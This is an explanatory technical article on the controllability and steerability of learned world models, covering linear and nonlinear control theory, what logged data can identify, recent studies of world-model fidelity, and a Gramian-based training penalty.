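# Controllability and steerability of learned world models

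## What controllability means, and what a learned world model is

A world model is a model learned from data that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. Engineers use world models so that a robot or software agent can try out actions in simulation before carrying them out. Controllability is an older idea from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, vehicles and industrial plants. A system is controllable if its inputs can drive it from every allowed starting state to every state in a stated target set. For a system with known linear equations, this can be checked with a few lines of algebra. The dynamics of a world model are a neural network with millions of fitted parameters, for which no comparable algebra exists. Determining whether an agent that plans with such a model can get where its user wants, or can end up somewhere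 dangerous, therefore requires measurement as well as mathematics.

Control theorists used predictive models to choose actions in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source platform for training and testing world models. They mostly used equations derived by hand. Today, neural networks learn the predictive model from raw data such as video. The vocabulary still comes from control theory and is easiest to learn there.

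### Linear systems and the Kalman test

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes what the system will do. The input is whatever the controller may choose at each step: a force, a voltage, a steering angle. In the simplest case the state x(t) is a vector with n entries, and the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the input u(t):

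x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A describes how the system moves when the input is zero, and B describes how the input enters.

The reachable set from a state consists of all states that some allowed sequence of inputs can produce from it within a given time. Sontag's *Mathematical Control Theory* (1998) calls a system completely controllable if the reachable set from every state is the whole state space. For a linear system with unlimited inputs, if every state can be reached from the origin, then every state can be reached from every other state.

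Starting from the origin, the state after one step is B u(0). After two steps it is AB u(0) + B u(1), and so on. The states within reach in n steps are therefore exactly the combinations of the columns of

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

and the system is controllable if and only if C has rank n, that is, if its columns point in n independent directions. This is the Kalman rank test. There is no need to look beyond n steps. From the origin the reachable set is a subspace that can only grow, and Sontag proves that once a step fails to enlarge it, no later step will. Only n dimensions are available, so the growth ends after n steps at the latest. Where the rank falls short, some weighted sum of the state's entries stays at zero whatever the inputs are, and a change of coordinates splits the state into a part that the inputs influence and a part that they never touch.

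A cart on a track has position x₁ and velocity x₂. At each step the position increases by the velocity, so A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the input changes the velocity, then B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). The columns B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2. If the input instead shifts the position directly, then B and AB both equal (1, 0), and the rank is 1. The velocity then never changes, so a cart that starts at rest at the origin can only reach states with x₂ = 0.

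The test takes no account of how large the inputs have to be. Sontag points out an odd consequence in continuous time, where a linear system that can reach a state from the origin at all can do so in an arbitrarily short time. No physical system behaves like that, since the inputs would have to grow without limit. So let the first cart have inputs between -1 and 1. Two steps from the origin lead to the state (u(0), u(0) + u(1)), and the two-step reachable set is a parallelogram:

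```
x2
 2                           o  (1, 2)
                         . . .
 1                   . . . . .
                 . . . . . . .
 0   (-1, 0) o . . . . . . . o  (1, 0)
             . . . . . . .
-1           . . . . .
             . . .
-2  (-1, -2) o

x1          -1       0       1
```

The state (5, 0), a cart at rest five units away, lies well outside it, although the cart is controllable. Reaching that state takes five steps. The farthest position at which the cart can be at rest in four steps is 4.

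The controllability Gramian, W = C Cᵀ, measures how hard each state is to reach. The smallest sum of squared inputs that brings the system from the origin to a state z in n steps is zᵀW⁻¹z. Each eigenvector of W is a direction in state space. A large eigenvalue means that modest inputs move the state far in that direction, and an eigenvalue of zero means that no input moves it in that direction. For the controllable cart, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues of about 2.62 and 0.38, so moving one unit in the hardest direction takes about seven times as much squared input as moving one unit in the easiest. For the other cart, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue is in the velocity direction, so no input can change the velocity. Because the Gramian measures controllability by degree rather than as a yes or no, a training procedure can include a penalty on it.

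### What changes when the system is nonlinear

Much of the theory of nonlinear systems concerns continuous-time equations of the form ẋ = f₀(x) + u₁f₁(x) + … + uₘfₘ(x). Here f₀, the drift, is the motion with the inputs at zero, and each fⱼ is the direction in which input j pushes the state. Because these directions vary with the state, switching between inputs can produce movements that no single input produces. *Lie brackets* (LaValle, 2020) illustrates this with a two-wheeled vehicle whose inputs are driving and turning. If the vehicle briefly drives forward, turns, drives backward and turns back, it faces the way it did at the start but has shifted sideways, although its wheels cannot roll sideways. Drivers do something similar when they parallel park. The shift is proportional to the square of the duration of each movement. As the movements get shorter, the direction of the shift approaches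 that of the Lie bracket of the two vector fields. Brackets of brackets give further directions.

The nonlinear counterpart of the rank test counts the independent directions that these brackets span at a given state. If they span all n, the system is accessible from that state, meaning the reachable set has an interior (it fills an n-dimensional volume). For analytic systems (those whose equations have convergent power series), the test is both necessary and sufficient for accessibility, as Lewis (2012) explains in *Fundamental problems in geometric control theory*.

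Accessibility is weaker than controllability. Beauchard and Pozzoli (2026), in *Small-time controllability of affine systems and quadratic Lie brackets*, and LaValle (2020), in *Handling Control-Affine Systems with Drift*, both show this with the system ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = x₁². The Lie brackets span the plane, so the reachable set has positive area. But x₂ can never decrease, so all of that area lies on one side of the start. The bracket that points along x₂ contains the input's vector field twice, so reversing the input flips the bracket's sign twice and leaves its direction unchanged.

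Such one-way directions can cancel. Lewis considers a system with two inputs that set the rates of change of x₁ and x₂, while x₃ changes at the rate x₁² + αx₂². If α is negative, one input can push x₃ up and the other can push it down, so the system can leave the origin in every direction. If α is zero or positive, it cannot. Beauchard and Pozzoli prove more generally that, given a rank condition on the brackets and a technical finiteness condition, only brackets quadratic in an input can prevent the system from reaching every state from every other in arbitrarily short time. Those brackets vanish in a linear system, so the sufficiency of the Kalman test is a special case of this result.

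Limits on the inputs can also affect controllability. In another of Lewis's examples, x₃ changes at the rate x₁²(1 + u₂/2). If both inputs stay below 2 in size, that rate is never negative, so x₃ cannot fall. With a limit above 2, x₃ can fall, and the system can leave the origin in every direction. A test that uses only brackets of the drift and control fields cannot detect this difference, because those fields don't include the limits. *Some complexity questions regarding controllability* (Sontag, 1988) shows that, for one class of nonlinear systems, an algorithm can decide accessibility in polynomial time but deciding controllability is NP-hard, so a fast general test for controllability is unlikely to exist.

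World models also usually advance in discrete steps, and the learned step need not be invertible, so two states may have the same successor. Sontag warns in his textbook that non-invertible systems behave in much more complicated ways in discrete time than systems do in continuous time. Under the rule x(t+1) = 0, for example, every state reaches the origin, but the origin reaches no other state. A less trivial example from the same book is x(t+1) = u(t)E x(t), where E has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the starting state is (1, 0). After T steps the reachable states form the line x₂ = T x₁, which is different for every T. Looking n steps ahead therefore no longer reveals the whole reachable set, and even together the lines never fill an area. A theorem about a neural network's reachable set has to come from the network's particular structure or from a method other than these tests.

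### The parts of a world model, and how a planner uses them

Most world models have two core parts. An encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera frame, into a vector called the latent state. The latent dynamics, which many papers call the predictor, map a latent state and an action to the next latent state. Some models add a decoder that turns latent states back into images.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model, with an encoder of about 5 million parameters and a predictor of about 10 million. It trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, using recordings of frames and actions without rewards. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder computes from the actual next frame, plus a term that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution. The extra term is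 there to prevent collapse. Without it, the model could map every frame to the same vector and predict that vector perfectly. The reachable set of a collapsed model is a single point, so every goal appears to have been reached before the agent moves.

World models often leave out the decoder. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) explains that *TD-MPC2*, a reinforcement-learning method, does so because reconstructing images takes a lot of computation and much of what they show is irrelevant to control. *TD-MPC2* instead has networks that predict reward and long-run value. Leaving out pixels can make planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that predicts in latent space, needs about 16 seconds of planning per action, against about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels under comparable conditions. Without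 a decoder, however, people can't view the predictions as images, and a reachable set of latent vectors has no clear meaning until someone relates it to positions, objects or events.

Another difference from the cart is that a world model's encoder has to infer the state from observations, whereas the textbook theory starts from known coordinates. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) centres its analysis on this difficulty. Control theory pairs controllability with observability, the property that a system's outputs over time suffice to determine its state.

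Authors disagree about whether a world model includes the part that picks the actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) counts this part, the control model, as a component. Maes and colleagues, in *stable-worldmodel*, say that a world model is not itself a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The narrower usage is more convenient for questions of reachability, because the reachable set depends on the dynamics and the allowed actions, and the policy then determines which part of that set the agent visits.

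One way to obtain a policy is to train it inside the model by reinforcement learning, after which the agent can run without the model. Model predictive control (MPC) keeps the model in use. In *LeWorldModel* it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current frame and a picture of the goal into two latent states.
2. The planner samples many candidate action sequences and uses the latent dynamics to roll each one forward to a fixed horizon.
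3. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted latent state and the goal's latent state.
4. It adjusts the sampling distribution to resemble the best-scoring sequences and samples again, for several rounds. This is the cross-entropy method.
5. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new frame, and the cycle starts over.

Replanning matters because each prediction in a rollout is the input to the next, so errors build up with the horizon. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a later variant for robot control, keeps the decoder-free design and this style of planning. The planner searches the model's reachable set at the horizon for the point closest to the goal in latent space. If the goal lies outside that set, the closest point may be a dead end.

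### Two wishes behind one word

Someone who asks for a controllable agent may want it to be able to reach the states its user chooses, and may also want it to be unable to reach states that nobody wants, such as a collision. These goals can conflict because the first requires at least one allowed input sequence that leads to each chosen state, while the second requires that no allowed sequence leads to an unwanted one.

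A system that passes the Kalman test can, with unlimited inputs, reach every harmful state as well as every useful one. Suppose the cart derails at a velocity of 2. With inputs of up to 1, it can derail in two steps, at the upper right or lower left corner of the parallelogram. Halving the input limit delays the earliest possible derailment to the fourth step, but also slows every useful journey. A better restriction would depend on the state, forbidding acceleration only when the cart is already moving fast. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes this approach for robots that plan from camera images. It defines a safe set in latent space and has the planner look for trajectories that stay inside the set with a margin.

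One successful run is enough to prove that a state is reachable. Proving that a state is unreachable requires a bound on all allowed sequences at once, no matter how many runs have missed it. This usually means computing an over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

### The model, the world and the planner

Either wish can refer to three sets of states: those reachable in the model, as determined by its latent dynamics and the allowed actions; those reachable in the world; and those that a given planner or user actually reaches.

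A learned world model's predictions can differ from what the real system does. *Pixels to Proofs* writes the true next latent state as the model's prediction plus an error that appears only when the agent acts in the real system. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) analyses latent dynamics fitted with a linear model, whose estimated matrices are Â and B̂. Its error is the difference between the true expected next latent state and the prediction Âz + B̂u. The error grows when actions push the latent state off the data manifold, the region of latent space that the training data occupy and where developers have measured the model's error. The paper computes its Gramian from Â and B̂, so whether the Gramian describes the real system as well as the fitted model depends on this error.

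The cart shows how much a fitted model's controllability can differ from the real system's. Let the true B be (1, 0), so that no input affects the velocity, and let a fit to noisy data give B̂ = (1, 0.01). The matrix C now has rank 2, so the model passes the Kalman test, as it would with any nonzero error in that entry. The Gramian is more informative. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 5 billionths, which shows that some states take very large inputs to reach. To end at position 0 with a velocity of 1 after two steps, the model requires inputs of -10,000 and 10,100. Applied to the real cart, those inputs would leave the velocity at zero and put the cart at position 100. Since noise rarely leaves an exact zero in a fitted matrix, the rank of a fitted model is weak evidence about the world. The eigenvalues also mean little unless they are compared with the size of the fitting error.

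A model can also omit events that are possible in the world. Contacts, occlusions and changes in physical parameters appear only under particular behaviour, and *stable-worldmodel* (Maes et al.) notes that the training data may contain no examples of them. So a model that predicts familiar data well may still get the dynamics wrong when an agent intervenes. This matters most when the goal is to keep an agent away from harm, because an accident missing from the model's reachable set may still be possible in the world.

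Every state a planner attains in the world is reachable there, but these states can be a small part of the reachable set. A planner that tries only constant inputs on the first cart attains only one diagonal of the parallelogram, from (-1, -2) to (1, 2). Real planners can fail in this way. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) argues that latent states can contain the information needed for control while the planner still ranks candidate actions badly. It attributes the failures it studied to scoring by straight-line distance to the goal in latent space. More search may not fix this, because *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that broad search can favour the candidates for which the learned objective extrapolates.

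Steerability, the term for this practical side, is how reliably a user or planner gets the outcome it asks for with the inputs it has. It is assessed by measurement, which provides most of the evidence available for the largest models. *GenCtrl* (2026) is a toolkit for estimating the reachable sets of language and image generators, which are difficult to derive analytically. It draws starting states and inputs from chosen probability distributions and estimates the set from the outputs, with statistical guarantees. Those guarantees are relative to the chosen distributions, so the sample may miss an output that only a very unusual prompt produces, and a user who searches for that prompt deliberately might still find it.

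## When data reveal how actions change the state

A reachable set computed from a world model is only as accurate as the model's predictions of how actions change the state. The model learns these effects from logged data, but even a long, noise-free log may not determine them if whoever collected the data chose the actions by a fixed rule.

Take a system with one state variable, x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t), and a controller that sets u = -0.5x at every step. The log shows states 8, 4, 2, 1 and inputs -4, -2, -1. Every pair (a, b) with a - 0.5b = 0.5 reproduces it exactly. With inputs limited to between -4 and 4, three of these pairs lead to very different reachable sets from x = 8:

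| (a, b) | Effect of the input | Reachable in one step | Reachable in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | pushes x up | 4 to 12 | 0 to 16 |
| (0.5, 0) | none | 4 only | 2 only |
| (0, -1) | pushes x down | -4 to 4 | -4 to 4 |

More entries from the same controller would not help, since all three pairs predict them correctly too. A fitting procedure will still return one pair, for reasons unrelated to the system. Least squares, if it picks the smallest coefficients that fit, returns a = 0.4 and b = -0.2. If the true pair is (1, 1), this model matches every entry in the log but gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. A single entry that breaks the controller's rule is enough to identify the true pair. For example, with x = 1 and u = 0, the next state equals a, and the earlier entries then determine b.

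The same holds when the state and action are vectors. If u = Kx throughout the log, with K fixed, then the logged states satisfy x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t). We can therefore identify at most the sum A + BK from the log, and infinitely many pairs (A, B) give the same sum.

### Data informativity

*Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what can be concluded about a linear system from a noise-free log of its states and inputs. The log is informative for a property if every linear system that could have produced it has that property. Only one system fits the log if and only if the logged states and inputs, stacked into a matrix with n + m rows (n for the state, m for the input), have rank n + m. If the inputs all follow the rule u = Kx, the input rows are linear combinations of the state rows, so the rank is at most n and more than one system fits.

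A log can fail this test and still be enough to prove that the system is controllable. In one of their examples, the state goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) under an input of 1, and then to (0, 1) under an input of 0. The first step gives B = (1, 0), and the second gives AB = (0, 1), which is the first column of A. The second column remains unknown, but B and AB are independent whatever its entries are, so every system consistent with the log passes the Kalman test. The log doesn't determine every reachable set, however. From the origin, the two-step set depends only on B and AB, which are known, but the three-step set also depends on A²B, which is the unknown second column of A.

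Van Waarde and colleagues also give a general test. Let the columns of X₋ be the logged states and those of X₊ their successors. The data are enough to prove controllability if and only if X₊ - λX₋ has rank n for every complex number λ. When a fixed linear rule chooses the actions, X₊ = (A + BK)X₋, so the rank falls below n whenever λ is an eigenvalue of A + BK. A log collected this way therefore can't prove controllability, however long it is. In the scalar example, the rank drops at λ = 0.5, and one of the pairs that fit the data, (0.5, 0), is uncontrollable.

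Finding a controller that stabilises the system can take less data than identifying the system, because one feedback rule may stabilise every system that fits the log. If a fixed linear rule produced the log, though, the theorem in *Data informativity* implies that the only rule that could do this is the one that produced the log. Finding the optimal controller for a quadratic cost takes essentially as much data as full identification. A log recorded under one controller may therefore be enough to imitate that controller but not to plan anything else.

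Real logs contain noise, so more systems are consistent with them. *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (Sasahara, 2025) studies perturbed data and still requires that all systems consistent with the data can be controlled to meet the objective. The review *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) notes that designing a controller this way amounts to robust control, which means designing one controller for a whole family of possible systems.

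### When training recovers the true dynamics

All of this assumes that the log contains the state, but a world model's encoder has to infer the state from camera frames. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, from July 2026, proves that under certain conditions training recovers both the state and the effect of actions on it.

The theorem is about a world in which the true latent state z follows

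z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + noise

The noise is Gaussian and independent of the state and the action. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and states follow a standard Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time. Each observation is an unknown but invertible function of the state z, so a single frame contains the whole state. The learner trains much as LeWorldModel does, except that its encoder's outputs must follow a standard Gaussian distribution exactly.

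The data must also meet two conditions. The first, spectral separation, is that the smallest eigenvalue of R, the covariance of Az + Bu, exceeds the square of the largest. Az + Bu is the part of the next state that can be predicted from the current state and action, and the eigenvalues of R, which lie between 0 and 1, give the predictable share of the variance in each direction. The second is that actions still vary in every direction once the state is fixed. The paper measures this by ρ, the smallest eigenvalue of the actions' covariance given the state, which must be positive.

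Under these conditions, every encoder and predictor that reach the minimum of the training loss satisfy

encoder output = Qz, and prediction = Q(Az + Bu)

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The predictor is then correct for all states and actions, including actions that the data-collecting policy rarely took. For reachability, Q is harmless. It preserves distances, so the model's reachable set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the true one and the Gramian keeps its eigenvalues. But the theorem recovers only the mean of the next state. A reachable set computed from that mean leaves out whatever disturbances can add.

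In the proof, the encoder's output has a fixed total variance, so minimising the prediction error means maximising the variance that the predictor can explain. Any encoder can be written as a sum of a linear function of z and curved functions (Hermite polynomials of degree two and higher). The predictable share of the variance is at least the smallest eigenvalue of R for a linear function, and at most the square of the largest eigenvalue for a curved one. If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5, this share is at least 0.5 for linear functions and at most 0.36 for curved ones, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces the linear map to be orthogonal. If the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, the bound for curved functions is 0.81, and the proof no longer rules out a nonlinear encoder. When the encoder is Qz, the predictor must equal Q(Az + Bu) wherever there are data. Because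 actions vary in every direction, the data cover the whole space of states and actions, and continuity extends the equality to any remaining points.

Training never reaches the exact minimum, and the theorem's guarantee becomes much weaker when ρ is small. The paper constructs a predictor whose error on logged behaviour exceeds the minimum by only δ, but whose error is δ/ρ when the actions have unit variance around the policy's average. If the policy follows a linear rule and adds random exploration of standard deviation σ, then ρ = σ², so at σ = 0.2 the error on the wider range of actions is 25δ. At σ = 0 the policy is the fixed rule of the scalar example, and the data again constrain only A + BK. The construction shows that an error of this size is possible, but not that it is the largest possible.

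The experiments use two-dimensional states and actions, four invertible distortions as stand-ins for a camera, and 100,000 transitions per run. In one series, the actions are fully random and the smaller eigenvalue of R rises from 0.1 to 0.6, crossing the theorem's threshold of 0.36. Errors in both the state and the dynamics fell smoothly as it rose, with no jump at the threshold, so the condition is sufficient but probably not necessary. In another series, σ rises from 0 to 1. At σ = 0, the models predicted logged behaviour accurately but were far off for other actions. A planner then used these models to choose among 210 action sequences, each holding one action constant for six steps. With little exploration, the predicted endpoints formed a distorted version of the true reachable set, and the planner's chosen sequences ended far from their predicted endpoints. With ample exploration,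 the two sets nearly coincided, and the planner reached its goals almost exactly.

Ordinary robot and video data violate most of the assumptions. A single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving or what is behind an obstacle, so the observation is not invertible. Contacts make the dynamics nonlinear, and motor limits keep actions within a bounded range, whereas a Gaussian is unbounded. A skilled human operator does nearly the same thing whenever the same situation comes up, which pushes ρ towards zero. If the operator brakes at a sound that the camera doesn't record, the action is also correlated with what the model treats as noise. Internet video usually has no action labels, and a predictor without actions learns only an average over what the people filmed tended to do. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. The lack of action variation is the easiest of these problems to fix, because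 whoever collects the data can add random perturbations to the actions where it is safe.

### High rewards with wrong dynamics

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (October 2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined what three existing kinds of world model learn in practice. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations and trains on reward, TD-MPC2 trains on reward without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel uses neither reconstruction nor reward. The study used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent has to swing up a pole, and in Reacher, it has to bring the tip of a two-link arm to a target. The simulator supplies the true state, so the researchers could compare it with what the models had learned.

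They call a world model faithful if distinct states have distinct latent states, and if predicting the next latent state from the current one gives the same result as encoding the actual next state. They measure this agreement with latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the beginning of an episode and predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. LRC is the R² between these predictions and the encoder's latent states for the actual later states. A value of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. Because the latent states of a collapsed model can also be easy to predict, they train separate networks to read positions and velocities from the latent states.

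These are some of the CartPole results. "Frame + velocity" means a single image and the true velocities, which the model receives only when it encodes observations, not while it predicts.

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | frame + velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
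| LeWorldModel | true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | frame + velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When given a frame and velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward as when given the true state, but its predictions 30 steps ahead, less than a second of simulated time, were nearly worthless. A reachable set computed by rolling its latent dynamics forward that far would describe very little of the real cart and pole. The authors suggest that training on reward permits task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks hold predictive information that the latent dynamics lack. LeWorldModel predicted accurately but earned a low reward. It has no policy to fall back on, and swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps.

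Velocity was the hardest thing to recover from pixels. Two images of a pole at the same angle look identical whichever way it is swinging, so the model has to infer the motion from several frames. With one frame, the error in reading out velocity from TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel was about 130% of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. With three frames it was 10 to 11%, and with the true velocities supplied it was below 2%. Supplying the true velocities to the three-frame version of TD-MPC2 raised its ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but supplying them to DreamerV3 did not help. This weakness matters a great deal for a reachable set because an error in velocity shifts every later position.

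Missing velocities explain only part of the failure. In a further test, the models received the full state of the cart and pole, scrambled by an invertible function of up to three layers, so no information was lost. LeWorldModel still solved the task only when the function had one layer or none. This does not refute the identifiability theorem, because the cart and pole are not a linear Gaussian system. But the theorem describes the best possible encoder, and the test shows that training may not find a good one even when the observations contain the full state.

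The test episodes use random actions, whereas the two reward-trained models learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, which may account for some of their errors. This difference can't explain most of the gap in CartPole, because the versions that received the true state did well over ten steps on the same kind of test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider claim in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That fits the models trained on pixels but is too broad, because LeWorldModel with the true state reached an LRC of 99.9% and a high reward. They describe their results as counterexamples from three simple, deterministic environments, and do not claim that every latent world model fails this way.

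### What success at many goals implies

Success at a single task is thus weak evidence that an agent has the dynamics right. Success at a wide range of goals is much stronger evidence, according to a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It has to satisfy a regret bound: for each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 - δ times the best that any agent could achieve. Then its choices of action determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with

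|P̂ - P| ≤ √( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's behaviour. The agent has to go to s and take action a ten times. Before starting, it bets either that s′ will follow at most r times or that it will follow more than r times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If P is 0.3, the most likely count is 3, so a good agent bets on "more than r" for r = 0, 1 and 2 and switches to "at most r" at r = 3. An observer can infer from this switch that P is near 0.3. More repetitions, which need deeper goals, give a finer estimate, while a less competent agent may switch at the wrong value of r and make the estimate less accurate.

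The goals in this procedure make the agent take actions it might otherwise never choose, so the resulting data reveal more than a log of routine behaviour. In the scalar example, going from x = 2 to x = 3 takes an input of 1 if (a, b) is (1, 1), and an input of -3 if it is (0, -1). An agent that has learned only from the log cannot tell which system it is in, so it will fail at this goal in at least one of them.

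The main result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the next state while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions suggest that the main result can hold under weaker assumptions than the theorem makes. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so no useful regret bound held, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

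Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that a smaller class of goals is enough. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also treats partial observation, for environments that restart between episodes. It recovers the dynamics of the observations, which describe what the agent will see next.

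None of this guarantees that an agent's "world model" component is accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the agent's policy, and they state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem is therefore compatible with the CartPole results of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which had also trained for only one task. To get a reachable set, an engineer would have to extract the transition probabilities by querying the agent, one transition at a time. The method also assumes a finite list of states, which a robot's camera does not provide.

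The bound is also weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.075 when the true probability is 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.005, so the recovered model may give that transition a probability of zero and omit its outcome from the reachable set. Accidents are often rare transitions, and many are also irreversible. The theorem excludes irreversible events, such as a cart derailing with no way back onto its track, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

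## Training a model to be controllable

Ordinary training optimizes a world model's predictions but not its controllability. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to change this by adding terms to the training loss or constraints to the network. Some try to enlarge the set of states the latent dynamics can reach. Others try to make the latent state keep whatever the agent's actions can affect. A developer who worries about harmful states may instead want a small reachable set, which requires a different kind of training. A training term needs a graded measure of controllability, but the Kalman rank test gives only a pass or fail, and almost every fitted model passes.

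### Why fitted models pass the rank test

Suppose two quantities decay independently, so that A has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), and the input enters only the first, so that B = (1, 0). The system is uncontrollable because no input affects the second quantity. For a general B = (b₁, b₂), the determinant of the matrix C is -0.1b₁b₂, which is zero only if b₁ or b₂ is exactly zero. As with the fitted cart in the first section, a small estimation error is enough for the model to pass the rank test, such as one that turns B into (1, 0.001). In larger systems, too, the rank falls short only when certain polynomials in the entries of A and B are all zero, and random errors have zero probability of making them so. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) therefore calls controllability a generic property.

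The fitted model passes, but it needs enormous inputs. Moving the second state from 0 to 1 in two steps and returning the first to 0 takes inputs of -10,000 and 9,000, whose squares add up to about 1.8 × 10⁸. If the first state may end anywhere, the sum falls to about 610,000, but the first state ends near 1,050.

A more useful number is the distance to uncontrollability, the size of the smallest change to A and B that makes the system uncontrollable. It equals the smallest singular value of the matrix [A - λI, B], minimised over all complex numbers λ. If the fitting error is smaller than the fitted model's distance, the real system must be controllable too. In the example, changing one entry by 0.001 destroys controllability, so the distance is at most 0.001. The fitting error is at least that large, so the real system may or may not be controllable.

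Large systems can be nearly uncontrollable even when no single link is weak. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) analyzes a chain of n states in which each state feeds the one before it and the input enters only at the last state. If all the coefficients equal ρ, the chain's distance from the nearest uncontrollable system is ρ sin(π/(n+1)). With ρ = 0.9, that distance is about 0.25 for 10 states and 0.028 for 100, so the longer chain needs a much more accurate fit before anyone can conclude that it is controllable.

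Weak links also make a system hard to learn from data. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) describe a system whose input sets the second state, which feeds the first with a small coefficient α. To stabilise the first state, a controller has to push it in the right direction, so the learner needs to know the sign of α. As α approaches zero, the number of samples needed to learn the sign grows without limit. Requiring that the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian is not too small could exclude such cases. Tsiamis and colleagues instead set a minimum strength for the coupling between states, because the Gramian requirement might also exclude many systems of interest, including chains like this one.

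### A penalty on the Gramian

An early attempt to train for controllability, *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems* (Sharma, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023), uses the Gramian directly. It starts from *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015), a model that learns from images. That model's encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over latent states, a second network predicts the next latent state, and a decoder turns the prediction back into an image.

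The latent dynamics f(z, a) are nonlinear, so there is no fixed A and B. At each latent state z in the training data, the method computes two Jacobians, the matrices of partial derivatives of f. The derivatives with respect to z serve as A(z) and those with respect to the action as B(z). From these it builds C(z) = [B(z), A(z)B(z), …] as in the linear case, and the local Gramian W(z) = C(z)C(z)ᵀ. Training then minimises

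prediction loss - β × (average of ln det W(z) over the data)

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm falls towards minus infinity if any eigenvalue approaches zero. The term therefore acts most strongly on the direction in which the inputs have the least effect. The weight β controls the trade-off between this term and prediction accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, with 15,000 transitions each. One was a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, shown in 48 × 48 pixel images and compressed into two latent numbers. The other was a cart with a pole balanced on it, shown in 80 × 80 pixel images and compressed into four. They planned with MPC in the latent space, applied the actions in the simulator, and computed the cost from the simulator's true states.

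For the pendulum, the MPC cost was about 9% lower at β ≈ 0.5 than without the penalty, and the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was three orders of magnitude larger. As β rose towards 5, the cost went up again because the penalty outweighed the prediction loss and the model no longer fitted the data well. In the example rollouts, the penalised model followed the true motion more closely after seven to nine steps. Each point on the pendulum's cost curve averages 20 models, each run on 300 trajectories, according to the 2024 conference version. Sharma and colleagues report a similar pattern for the cart and pole and say that β = 0.5 lowers the cost there, whereas the first version of the paper gave 0.005.

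### What the penalty can get wrong

A larger Gramian need not mean more control, because its size depends on the units of the latent state. Suppose that training replaces every latent state z with Tz, where T is an invertible matrix, and adjusts the other networks to match. The latent dynamics then have the matrices TAT⁻¹ and TB, so C becomes TC and W becomes TWTᵀ. Therefore

ln det W increases by 2 ln |det T|

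although every action still leads to exactly the same predicted image. Stretching the latent space by a factor of 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. A stretch by about 32 would account for the entire thousandfold increase in the pendulum's smallest eigenvalue.

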